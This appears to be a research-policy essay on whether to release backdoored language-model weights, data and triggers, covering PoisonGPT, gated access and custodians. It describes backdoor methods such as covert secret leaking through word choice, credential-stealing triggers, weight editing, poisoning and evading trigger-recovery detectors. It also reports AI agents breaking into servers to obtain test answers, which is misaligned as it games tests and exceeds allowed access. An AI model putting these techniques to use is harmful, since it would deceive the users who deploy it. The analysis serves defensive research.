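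They then ran the original and altered models through ToxiGen, a test for toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. The conclusion may well be right, but this result is weak evidence for it, because a test for toxic language wouldn't be expected to detect a mistake about the moon landing.

They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which is EleutherAI without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the genuine account, so the disguise depended on someone mistyping or misreading the name. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), they stated on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. They did not disclose there that the model would give a false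 answer.

People downloaded PoisonGPT more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository for breaking its terms of service. Huynh and Hardouin said Hugging Face acted because they had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. They then directed readers to a copy on Mithril's own account.

Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, defended the release to Vice. He was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded the model knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He doubted that anyone had used it in a product or left out the "h" by accident, and said that one altered fact in a fairly weak model could do little damage. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but hadn't mentioned the plan, because Huynh considered the model mainly educational. Looking back, he said that more coordination could have been useful "to properly market our findings".

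Vice called the project a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt", and pointed out that Mithril was using the article to advertise a product for certifying where models come from. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, also said the framing served as an advertisement. She thought Mithril had really shown how little anyone can learn about the data behind a model, and that Hugging Face's existing procedures would have limited the spread of such an upload. But she agreed with Mithril that the provenance of models matters and that current methods of examining them can miss important behaviour.

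Huynh was probably right that the harm was small, but his claim about who downloaded the model is only a guess. The disguise added very little to the research, because he and Hardouin could have demonstrated the edit and the benchmark result with an openly labelled model. They could have used the false name to measure how many people mistook the account for the real one, but they didn't. The disguise did bring publicity, but it also exposed strangers to a model that they might have taken for the original.

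Hugging Face's rule in 2023, as Tousignant gave it to Vice, was that "intentionally deceptive content goes against our content policy". That wording covers deception and does not ban backdoored models as such. The hub's practice in these cases is consistent with that reading. It disabled the lookalike repository, but Mithril could still offer the same weights under its own name, and in 2025 the BadSeek and Gaperon projects used the hub for models openly described as backdoored or poisoned. Hubs revise their policies, so researchers need to read the current version before uploading. Even an upload that complies may be unlawful, depending on the country.

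### Copies without labels

The main objection to releasing weights is that the warning label is on the web page, not in the model. Anyone can download a backdoored model and upload it again without the warning, under a more attractive name. The researcher can't recall these copies, and a hub can remove only those it recognises.

The usual reply is that researchers can choose a payload that would do little harm if this happened. Lasnier and colleagues, for example, defend their study on the grounds that Gaperon's makers gave it harmless triggers for safety research. How well this reply works depends on the release.

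| Release | What its makers published | Payload | Does the reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon | Weights, data and code | Switches to French or German | Yes |
| TrojAI | Weights, with labels and metadata | Wrong output, which varies with the task | For most models |
| BackdoorLLM | Code, data and triggers | Ranges from needless refusals to harmful answers | Only for the mildest payloads |
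| BadSeek | Weights, code, configuration and data | Adds an outside script to web pages, passes fraudulent email | No |
| PoisonGPT | Weights and editing code | States one false fact | For the altered fact, but not for the editing method |

Someone who unknowingly used a renamed copy of Gaperon would, at worst, get an answer in the wrong language after typing three particular Latin words. Most TrojAI models are small or dated research models that few people would want to use. The 2,568 in its cyber-security category are a harder case, because if a company used one to screen files or network traffic, a wrong answer could let an attack through.

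BackdoorLLM's harmful-request data pairs 400 harmful instructions with harmful answers, and it remains harmful however it is presented. How much danger it adds depends on the model. The unaltered Mistral model in the study already complied with about 84% of harmful requests, so an attacker would gain little from adding a backdoor. The larger Llama 2 chat model complied with only 11%, but with 91% after training with the "BadMagic" trigger.

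BadSeek's weights are of limited use to a stranger because the backdoor loads its script from a domain that the developer controls. But if he let the domain lapse, its next owner would control the backdoor in every surviving copy. An attacker could also put a different domain into the published code and retrain the model in half an hour.

The same kind of substitution limits the protection that inert payloads give. The payload in a poisoned dataset is ordinary text, so if Mada had published his training examples, an attacker could have replaced the line that prints "Hacked" with a harmful one throughout the file and trained a new model for about $30. Changing the payload in his finished weights would take new poisoned examples and more training, and an attacker who had those examples could start from a clean model instead. So when the payload is inert, the weights may be safer to publish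 than the data and code, even though researchers often treat weights as the most dangerous part.

Inert payloads can also mislead researchers about how well a defence works. Li and colleagues found that CleanGen, the best defence they tested, cut the success rate of backdoors that cause refusals from 84% to 0.1%, but backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests still succeeded 42% of the time. They think this is partly because a refusal is nearly always the same sentence, which a defence can easily learn to suppress, while harmful answers vary. They warn that good results on the refusal task can give "a false sense of security". Lasnier and colleagues likewise leave open whether a harmful backdoor would use the model's existing mechanisms, as Gaperon's language switch does.

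A public collection containing only inert backdoors would favour detectors that work on the easiest cases. Defenders also need to test against backdoors with harmful payloads, but researchers who release those can't answer the objection that others might copy them by saying the payload is harmless.

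## The case for withholding weights and triggers

A researcher can publish what a backdoor does and how the attack works but withhold the altered weights, the poisoned data and the exact trigger. Many backdoor papers from 2025 and 2026 do some version of this. The argument is that an attacker could use a released model immediately but would need to do more work to build one from a description, and that defenders learn more from the mechanism than from any single example.

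### What the files add to the paper

Anyone can use a finished model as soon as they have downloaded it. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes the few steps left for an attacker. The attacker uploads the model to a hub as an improved tool for answering emails or summarising documents, and a company downloads it and gives it confidential text. The model then leaks a secret from that text through its choice of words. Words with even numbers in the model's vocabulary stand for 0 and those with odd numbers stand for 1, so the attacker only has to read the replies to recover the secret.

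The company has few ways of noticing a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents use their tools covertly, explains that benchmarks miss a backdoor because they average over ordinary use. The model card, in which the uploader describes the model, can also misstate how it was trained.

Someone who has only the paper must write the training examples, get the training to work and check that the backdoor stays hidden, which can take expertise. When Cao and colleagues mixed poisoned examples into their smaller model's training text at a rate of 0.1%, one of their backdoors never worked. At the same rate, their altered training process made it work 79% of the time. A reader would have to rebuild that process from the equations. Many backdoors are much simpler, though, and for those the missing files may delay a competent attacker by only hours.

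Withholding the weights also prevents accidents, even if an attacker could easily rebuild them. If researchers publish only a description, users can't mistakenly install a renamed copy of the model, which could harm them long after the person who uploaded it has lost interest. A researcher who withholds a model this year can also still release it next year, when detectors may have improved.

The claim that defenders mainly need the mechanism has some experimental support. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built six kinds of backdoor, including ones that made a model refuse harmless requests or give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. They then looked for what the backdoors had in common, using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate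 features. They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and to its clean original, and for each feature *i* they calculated

Δ*ᵢ* = (average activity of *i* in the backdoored model) − (average activity of *i* in the clean model)

A large difference suggests that the feature is related to the backdoor. In one model, five features ranked in the top ten by difference for at least two of the three backdoors examined. The team then turned these features down while the model was running. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor the team had not used in the search.

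Next they trained a detector on a single backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. It scored between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is too weak to rely on alone. The detector was close to guessing on a backdoor the team had made by editing the weights directly. The shared features also did not respond to a subtler backdoor, in which a model that had learned to link the year 2027 with Israeli content then favoured Israel in answers on unrelated subjects.

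Still, a security team could build this detector without the researchers' models, using the published method, publicly available autoencoders and one backdoored model of its own. This works only if defenders can make a suitable backdoored model themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues could do so with public methods, but few outsiders could have made Gaperon.

### Four combinations of files

Publishing a trigger without the weights adds little risk when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase. An attacker could pick any other rare word, so knowing this one helps only against copies of the model already in use, and there should be none if the researcher never released it. Defenders can search datasets for the phrase and test it on suspect models.

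A trigger is more useful to an attacker if the researcher has compared many and knows which work best. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) uses arbitrary single words as triggers and deliberately omits any "best" sets. A context trigger reveals more than a trigger phrase because it identifies a target.

Releasing a model's weights without the trigger is meant to stop attackers from activating the backdoor on demand, but they may be able to recover the trigger from the model, as Microsoft showed for fixed phrases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a second method, which uses the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Someone who knows how this method works can defeat it by freezing, during training, the layers it examines and then filling them with other changes, although this destroyed the backdoor about half the time. A researcher preparing a specimen for defenders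 would have little reason to take such precautions, so anyone releasing weights should assume that others will find the trigger if it is a fixed phrase.

Such a release gives defenders a fair test of their detectors. They know the model has a backdoor and can see whether a detector flags it. But they can't measure how often the backdoor works or confirm that a trigger they have recovered is the right one.

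Keeping a trigger secret may leave a user who unknowingly downloads a renamed copy of a backdoored model worse off, because many triggers occur in normal work. The backdoored model from Chaos Labs starts collecting passwords when someone asks it to "summarize today's meetings". In *Poison with Style*, the trigger is a code formatting style that common editor plugins apply automatically, and the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time. The backdoor in *SilentCall* depends on the date. An attacker doesn't have to supply any of these triggers, so secrecy only stops users from learning what to avoid. Secrecy does protect users when the trigger is a phrase so rare that only an attacker would enter it, but only until somebody recovers it.

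Publishing both the weights and the trigger gives defenders everything they need to measure the backdoor and study how it works, but it also leaves attackers needing only to find victims. If someone unknowingly runs a renamed copy of the model, any reader of the paper who can get text into its input can activate the backdoor.

The risk of releasing a model's weights depends on whether anyone would want to use the model. Meier and colleagues published their models and training data, but the models would be fairly ineffective in an attack. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell by 19% for one fully fine-tuned model and 55% for another. People who knew that some replies might be compromised correctly classified about 80% of individual replies. After further training on about 1,500 ordinary examples, one model could no longer transmit a complete secret. The models work without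 a trigger, so there was none to withhold.

In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) altered three popular models so that adding "cf" to a harmful request made them much more likely to comply. The models kept 97% to 99% of their original scores on general tests. This would make a renamed copy far harder to tell from the original, which strengthens the case for withholding the altered models.

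Releasing only the poisoned data still discloses both the trigger and the payload. An attacker can swap in another payload and train a new model on the examples, and may not need many. Mada cites work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model, whatever its size. Defenders can use the same examples to develop filters and to make backdoored specimens from any model they choose.

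People who download poisoned data by mistake are usually developers. Opening the file does no harm, but training on it puts the backdoor into the developer's product and exposes customers to it. This can happen even if nobody disguises the file, because people routinely merge datasets and a warning on the original page can easily get lost. Researchers who withhold weights as a precaution therefore have good reason to withhold the poisoned data too.

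### How researchers explain the choice

Cao and colleagues give the fullest explanation. They listed the people their work might affect, including model developers, end users and attackers, and considered how each might benefit or be harmed. They decided that publication would do more good than harm, but withheld the compromised models, the poisoned data and any automated attack pipeline.

Other papers address the matter in a sentence or two. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on image-recognition models, released code but no backdoored models. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) kept its poisoned data and altered models on the researchers' own machines. The paper argues that defenders need only its finding that an attacker who chooses examples carefully can succeed with fewer of them.

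*Lethe* (2025) presents a defence, and its team withheld the backdoored weights and exact triggers used to test it. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes an AI agent that produces poisoned data, and its team planned to release all the code and datasets after "sanitizing" the sensitive parts. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) and *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) give no explanation beyond answering "not applicable" to a checklist question about safeguards.

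| Paper | Files released, by its own statement | Files withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Code for finding and evaluating the shared features | Backdoored models, poisoned datasets | Risk of misuse; others can repeat the work using public attack methods |
| Cao and colleagues | A codebase | Backdoored models, poisoned datasets, automated attack pipelines | Risk of misuse |
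| *Poison-then-Hide* | Code needed to reproduce the results | Backdoored models | Risk of misuse |
| *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* | None mentioned | Backdoored models, poisoned datasets | None for the files themselves |
| *Lethe* | Scripts that generate backdoored models | Backdoored weights, exact triggers | Risk of misuse; an ethics guideline |
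| *The 'Sure' Trap* | None mentioned; reports overall results | "Best" triggers, models tuned for the strongest attack | Risk of misuse |
| *AutoBackdoor* | All code and datasets (planned) | Sensitive trigger phrases and weights, "sanitized before release" | Risk of misuse |
| *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* | None mentioned | Backdoored models, poisoned datasets | None |
| *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* | None mentioned | New models | None; describes the paper as posing "no such risks" |

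None of these statements gives a law as the reason for withholding anything. Cao and colleagues name respect for law as one of the Menlo principles, but they don't connect it to a statute or a particular file. *Lethe* refers to the USENIX ethics guidelines. Some researchers may have taken legal advice without mentioning it, but their published explanations are about misuse.

"Risk of misuse" is also too general a reason to settle whether material should be withheld. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on an attack against systems that recognise objects in images, included a plan to publish its code "to help reduce potential risks", on the grounds that open code promotes responsible use and better defences. A useful justification for withholding a file would explain what the file lets someone do that the paper does not.

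### Removing the harmful parts before release

Researchers can sometimes publish a file after removing the dangerous part. Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, did this with malware that changes its behaviour to avoid detection. In one test, the malware completed its tasks on a machine running four security products, none of which raised an alarm. Luo released the detector built to catch it, but published only the malware's general design and statistics on its behaviour. Luo also changed the malware's timing settings before publishing the old ones.

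Luo treats a second program, which generates variants of the malware, differently. The public version keeps the parts that create variants, select among them and measure the results, but omits the payload encryption, the list of disguises and the connections to a control server. The omitted parts are "structurally absent rather than switched off", so nobody can restore them by changing a setting, though a capable programmer could still write replacements. The ethics section describes this version as still in preparation, but the availability statement links to it as already released, with placeholders in place of the real actions.

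Backdoor researchers can treat their training code the same way, by leaving out the part that builds a harmful payload. Poisoned data is harder to make safe because even if a researcher replaces the trigger with a placeholder throughout the file, an attacker can substitute a new phrase.

Researchers cannot remove a backdoor from a model's weights and still have a useful specimen to release. Removing an adapter leaves the clean original, and training the backdoor away also removes what defenders wanted to examine. It is therefore unclear what *AutoBackdoor* means by "sanitized" weights. The workable option is to train the specimen with an inert payload from the start, as AISLE and the Gaperon project did.

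Researchers can also release their analysis tools while withholding the backdoored model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor that switches the model's language. The researchers released the sparse autoencoders they had trained to analyse it, but users must accept a licence that forbids using them, "or insights derived from them", to build models with harmful hidden behaviours. The licence makes the researchers' wishes clear, but it would be hard to tell whether an attacker had used an insight from the files.

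### Habit, weak results and detailed appendices

Some of this withholding may be habit. The checklist used for *Poison-then-Hide*, *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* and *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* includes a question about safeguards for releasing risky data or models. All three teams kept their models private, but only the *Poison-then-Hide* team showed that it had thought about why. It answered "yes" and presented withholding the models as a safeguard. The other two answered "not applicable", as a team can when it releases no risky data or models. Happe and Cito found the same lack of explanation among papers on hacking agents.

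Withholding a model still works as a precaution when researchers don't explain why they did it, because a private model can't harm strangers, whatever its makers intended. But researchers who withhold models out of habit don't distinguish between one that could do damage and one that switches to French, so they also deprive defenders of models that would have been safe to share.

Withholding can also hide weak results. Cao and colleagues write in their main text that the attack succeeds almost every time with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned. Their appendix reports a 79% success rate for one of the triggers at that level, and 100% only once the poisoned share reaches 0.5%. The attack is still effective, but the main text overstates its success rate. Readers can spot this because the team published its full results, but without the models they can't directly check the appendix figures.

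Researchers who keep files private can meet part of this objection by publishing complete results, including the failures, and by giving reviewers confidential access. They can also use outside tests, as Luo did by running the malware against commercial and open-source security products. The results are better evidence than a score on a test Luo designed, but Luo also ran the products, so readers still have to trust Luo to report the results honestly.

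The hardest objection to answer is that readers can use a detailed paper to reconstruct what its authors withheld. Cao and colleagues kept their attack pipeline private, but they printed the triggers, the target outputs, the equations and the training settings. They also link to a codebase without explaining how it differs from the withheld pipeline. Yin and colleagues discuss misuse in their ethics section but don't mention which files they release. Their paper contains the whole algorithm and a formula for computing the altered weights without a training run. The attack remained effective when they calibrated it with as few as 16 sample prompts.

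*Lethe* went further by supplying scripts that generate backdoored models. Anyone who can run the scripts can produce the weights, so releasing scripts instead of weights does very little to stop attackers. It does help prevent accidents, because nobody will mistake a script for a finished assistant and deploy it at work. Researchers who also want to slow attackers down have to leave out some of the settings and code that make the attack work, which makes it harder for other scientists to repeat.

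## The case for releasing weights only to vetted researchers

In a gated release, researchers publish the paper for everyone but give the dangerous files only to applicants they approve. The argument is that few people have a good reason to want a backdoored model, and most of them work somewhere that can vouch for them and can wait a few days. An attacker who plans to upload the model under a false name won't want to give their real name to get it. Some attackers will lie on the form, and others will build their own backdoor from the paper, but a gate can still be useful. It keeps a finished model away from strangers who might install it by mistake, while still letting detector builders test their tools on it and sceptics check the results.

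Researchers can also relax access restrictions later by approving more people or releasing the weights to everyone. Vetting may help legally too, because UK prosecutors distinguish between circulating a tool to a vetted group and posting it openly.

### How a gate works

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can require others to request access to it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, applicants must log in, agree to share their username and email address with the model's author, and accept any terms the author has set. The author can add questions, such as who employs the applicant or how they intend to use the model. By default, the hub then grants access immediately, so an author who wants to vet applicants has to turn on manual approval. The hub grants access only to individuals, not to organisations. The author can download a log of each applicant's name, email address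 and status, with the times of the request and decision, and can block anyone at any time.

A "gated" model may be available to users who have not been vetted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that users often get access just by agreeing to share their username and email address. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but it would do little to restrict access to a backdoored one, because anyone can accept a policy using a disposable email address.

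Biologists have thought harder about vetting because some of their AI tools could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels of checks, each adding to the one before. The levels are designed for biology, so the last column below is only a suggestion of how they might apply to backdoors.

| Risk level | What the gatekeeper checks | A backdoored model that might fit |
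|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A research model that switches language |
| 2 | Email address or phone number, and a link to a relevant institution or group | A popular coding model with an inert payload |
| 3 | Identity, by video call or official document, and ties to the scientific community | A popular coding model that writes insecure code after a rare phrase |
| 4 | The project itself, through funding papers, institutional support or a colleague | An agent that runs harmful commands in a context that arises in normal work |

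Approved applicants usually also have to accept terms, most often that they will use the files only for research and won't share them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, has unusually detailed terms. Security teams at the affected companies and accredited laboratories may apply for the unredacted prompts, responses and triggers, which they must agree in writing to keep confidential. Their access is logged and temporary, the material is watermarked, and they may not redistribute it.

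None of these terms physically prevents an approved researcher from copying a file. When an author blocks someone on Hugging Face, that person can't download the model again but keeps the first copy. A watermark may reveal who leaked a file, but Carter and Butchello warn that people who have a complete model can remove the watermark. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers it approved, but copies were circulating openly within about a week of the announcement.

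Limiting weights to vetted researchers also depends on the security of the computers that store them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for answers to a test broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

The surest way to prevent copying is to keep the weights file and let researchers use it only on the holder's system. SOMAR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, does this with data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Applicants submit CVs, ethics paperwork and a signed agreement, then work inside a secure virtual environment. *Getting & Managing Data Access*, by O'Neil and Deacy, describes similar rules for N3C, a US collection of millions of patients' health records. Each person applies separately for each project, and results go through a formal review before they leave the system.

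*Beyond the Binary* proposes sandboxes of this kind, where researchers could use a high-risk open-weight model without getting its raw weights. Many backdoor detectors have to read the weights, so they would need to run inside the sandbox, as they did in NIST's TrojAI competition. This works well for scoring a finished detector but less well for developing one, when a researcher may spend weeks examining a model with improvised tools.

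### What researchers have put behind gates

The clearest example for backdoors comes from Microsoft. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to ignore any text between two particular markers, so that a model reviewing code could miss a flaw planted there. He publicly released the detection tools and the programs that generate the training data. The backdoored models, the largest of which has 120 billion weights, are available only for research, and each request needs individual approval. Microsoft approved these arrangements through its responsible-AI review.

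Russinovich justifies releasing some files and restricting others by how each can be used. He argues that an attacker needs little more than a fine-tuning service and "one idea", whereas an auditor depends on calibration and implementation details that are easier to miss. He restricted the models because they are "directly usable artifacts".

This is a good reason to publish the detection tools, but a weaker reason to publish the data generators, which an attacker could use to train another copy. Restricting the weights to vetted researchers still prevents accidental use, and it probably slows an attacker who wants the largest model, which is expensive to train. It won't much delay one who wants the smallest, which has 4 billion weights. Defenders face the same training costs, so they also gain the most from access to the largest model.

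*Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned data that survives attempts to filter it out, argues that making researchers request access would offer no meaningful protection because the attack is so simple. The team published four clearly labelled poisoned datasets without this restriction. It didn't release the backdoored weights at all, although sharing them with vetted researchers might have allowed detector builders to use them.

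Some access restrictions apply to the less dangerous files. *LLM Forensics* released its analysis models, called Gaperon-Scope, under a licence that prohibits harmful use, but the backdoored Gaperon models were already public. Someone who refuses the licence can still download the backdoored models, but not the tool for studying the backdoor.

In *ADVERSA*, a study of automated jailbreaks, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) describes a system that broke the safety restrictions of three commercial models in 4 of 15 conversations. He withheld the prompts that worked but invited researchers who want to repeat the study to request the full files. He also withheld two of the five test objectives, offering summaries to "verified AI safety researchers" without explaining how he would verify them. Yet he lists the model that wrote the prompts among the study's public releases. Withholding the old prompts achieves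 little if anyone with that model can generate new ones.

Conference reviewers need a different arrangement because they are anonymous, and an ordinary access request would reveal their names to the authors. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents on private software environments, some of which contained unfixed flaws. During anonymous review, reviewers can request access through the review process, so the authors don't learn who is asking. *Unvalidated Trust* likewise offers its restricted material to editors and reviewers under the venue's confidentiality rules.

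Heldt and colleagues also published anonymised results and the scripts that analyse them. Anyone can recompute the paper's tables, but only people with controlled access can rerun the experiments. The team acknowledges that this limits independent checking and invites other researchers to apply for access. The equivalent for a backdoored model would be to publish every test score and let approved researchers verify that the model produces them.

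### Whether authors answer requests

When one author handles all requests for the weights, vetted researchers can get them only as long as that author answers email. Researchers in other fields have tested similar arrangements by asking colleagues for data or code they had promised to share on request, usually with disappointing results.

*A review of available software for adaptive clinical trial design* (2019) had one of the better results, obtaining code or a link to it from 14 of 22 authors. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reports getting 18 of 35 datasets. Twelve of the owners never replied, and three refused. *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (2024) followed up 84 publications from 2020 and got data for about 20%. About half of the authors didn't answer, and another 8% had email addresses that no longer worked. *A framework for linking literature-based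 knowledge integration and infrastructure-supported knowledge integration* (2026) reports the lowest figure. Of 35 studies whose files weren't already public, only one supplied usable data and code.

Even when authors reply, the files they send may not be enough to reproduce their findings. *Enforcing public data archiving policies in academic publishing* (2018) describes a test of 204 papers from the journal *Science*. The testers received data or code for 44% of the papers, but had enough information to reproduce the findings of only 26%. Some journals no longer accept promises to share files on request. The *Journal of Statistics and Data Science Education* generally doesn't allow them, and its *Guidelines and Best Practices to Share Deidentified Data and Code* (2024) call them "notoriously ineffective".

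These figures are stronger evidence against informal promises like Owiredu-Ashley's than against gates in general. Many of the authors probably had no procedure for handling requests and nothing to gain from answering. A team with a form, a named person to read it and a deadline should do better. But an author has more reason to hesitate before sharing a backdoored model than before sharing a spreadsheet. Researchers who run gates could settle this by publishing how many people applied, how many they approved and how long the decisions took. Hugging Face's log already contains most of this.

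### Exclusion and enforcement

Vetting favours people with institutional credentials. Carter and Butchello report that common measures of legitimacy are often biased towards rich, established institutions and against newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Owiredu-Ashley did his study without funding or computers from an institution, so he might struggle to show the institutional support that the strictest level requires.

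Formal rules can exclude people by rank. FaceBase, a repository of data on the development of the face, requires outside collaborators on controlled data to be permanent staff at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can work with the data only under an approved supervisor. Informal decisions may also favor rank. *The Dawn of Open Access to Phylogenetic Data* (2014) found that authors were more likely to grant requests from faculty than from students. Students and independent researchers do much of the work in security research, so vetting that worked this way would exclude many of the people it is meant to serve.

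A company that controls access to its own backdoored models may also have an interest in who checks its results, since the applicants may include competitors and critics. Russinovich's ethics section gives no criteria for approval or deadline for a decision. Refused applicants may have little recourse, since Hugging Face doesn't let them apply again. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user from the Harbin Institute of Technology used a public discussion page to ask Meta to reconsider a refusal.

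Gatekeepers can reduce the bias by accepting several kinds of evidence. Carter and Butchello would accept a reasonable explanation from someone who lacks the usual credentials, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to make these decisions rather than an automated check. For security researchers, a record of reported flaws or a recommendation from a known colleague could replace a university post. Published criteria and a right of appeal would also help, but none of these measures removes a company's conflict of interest.

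The terms of access are also hard to enforce. Whoever controls access can see who downloaded a model but not what they did with it, and someone who receives a leaked copy has never agreed to the terms.

Terms of use are more effective when the distributor knows who accepted them. ImmPort, a US repository for immunology data, requires formal identity verification, a review by federal employees and a signed agreement before anyone can download controlled data. People who complete these steps have a job and a career to lose. That should make an approved academic hesitate to email the weights to a friend, though it won't deter a criminal using a stolen identity.

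### A neutral custodian

An independent body could take over the decisions, which would address both the conflict of interest and the unanswered email. Biologists have set up such an arrangement. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a study showing that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin so that the companies that make DNA to order would not recognise them. The researchers spent ten months working confidentially with those companies and others on a fix, and delayed publication until it was widely in use. They then gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

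Researchers who want the files tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The files are sorted into tiers by how dangerous they are, and applicants can get access to some tiers without clearance for all of them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. The plan also provides for releasing material once the risk has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The journal Science accepted this arrangement when it published the paper.

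The design answers most of the objections to letting authors decide who gets access. It is less clear how well it works, because Microsoft described it when the paper came out, before the committee had a track record. It is also expensive. A small organisation with similar material told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and might need lawyers to draft its agreements.

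A custodian for backdoored models could be simpler. The whole TrojAI collection would fit on one hard drive. The custodian would not need a permanent endowment, because a backdoored copy of a model becomes less dangerous as people stop using the original. Making each file public on a fixed date, perhaps two or three years after publication, would limit the cost and eventually give independent researchers access.

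NIST is an obvious candidate because it managed the TrojAI collection, and so is the UK's AI Security Institute, which supplied Gaperon's poisoned data. Both belong to governments, however, and Carter and Butchello found that a platform run by the US government could deter researchers in other countries. One of their interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. Researchers might find it easier to trust a university archive or a group of conferences. Conferences already have reviewers who can judge whether a project is genuine, but they would need permanent staff to answer requests between annual meetings.

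## Does withholding slow attackers down?

People who favor publishing everything assume that anyone who could misuse a backdoored model could also build one from the paper. If so, withholding the files delays an attacker by a few days at most, and attacks should be about as common whether or not researchers release the files. People who favor withholding assume that many would-be attackers could upload a finished model but couldn't train one, so attacks should become more common after releases. The case for gated release depends on the same assumption, and on approved researchers not leaking the files.

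Withholding or gating files is harder to justify if attackers can rebuild them cheaply and easily. If attacks rose after researchers released their files, that would be evidence against publishing everything. There is no record of backdoor attacks that could show such a rise, so the evidence has to come from the cost of building backdoors, tests of AI agents that work from papers, and ordinary software, where there are enough attacks to count.

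### What a backdoor costs to build

The team at Chaos Labs gave themselves one day, tried several approaches and settled on LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. They connected it to an unmodified copy of Pi, a harness (the program that carries out a model's tool calls). When the user types the trigger phrase, the model issues tool calls that collect credentials, passwords and the session transcript and send them to a dummy web address.

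The team call their method naive and simple, and they published the trigger phrase. They give no success rate and say only that the model otherwise behaves "(relatively) normally". Few companies would trust such a small model to act as an agent, so it would attract few victims. The demonstration is good evidence that a capable team can get the mechanism working in a day, but weaker evidence that they could build a convincing backdoored model that quickly.

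Larger models don't seem to cost much more to backdoor. Mada spent about $30 on computing to backdoor models that programmers use. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Her model wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

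More ambitious backdoors take more resources to build. *Kerkoporta* (2026) aimed to build a coding agent that would carry out a complete attack, such as opening a remote connection for the attacker, and still do well on ordinary programming tests. The training used about 2,400 programming tasks correctly solved by a teacher model, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. This took four Nvidia A100 processors for a model with 4 billion weights and four of the newer B200s for one with 9 billion. Anyone can rent such processors, so the price wouldn't stop an organised criminal group. Getting the training to work is probably the greater obstacle, and releasing the finished model would remove it.

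*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes Microsoft's Lazarus attack, which needs no training. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, directly edited the weights of dormant neurons, which rarely activate in normal use, so that they would recognise a trigger and force the model to produce the attacker's command, one token per neuron. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which he changed ten neurons in a model with 8 billion weights and asked it to repair a server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

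Papailiopoulos had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Microsoft wrote in its blog post, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, that Claude Code had "discovered most of this threat autonomously". Claude Code was running Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. If an AI agent can work out an attack without a paper to follow, withholding a paper's files protects less than it used to. But Papailiopoulos knew what to ask and could judge the answers, and a novice might not have got as far.

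The same caution applies to all of these figures, because specialists built the backdoors and the prices don't include the expertise they already had. The figures show that withholding files would barely slow an attacker with similar skills, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would affect someone who has never fine-tuned a model.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

An attacker can also try to poison the text that someone else's model learns from. Earlier researchers had assumed that this takes a fixed share of the training data, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

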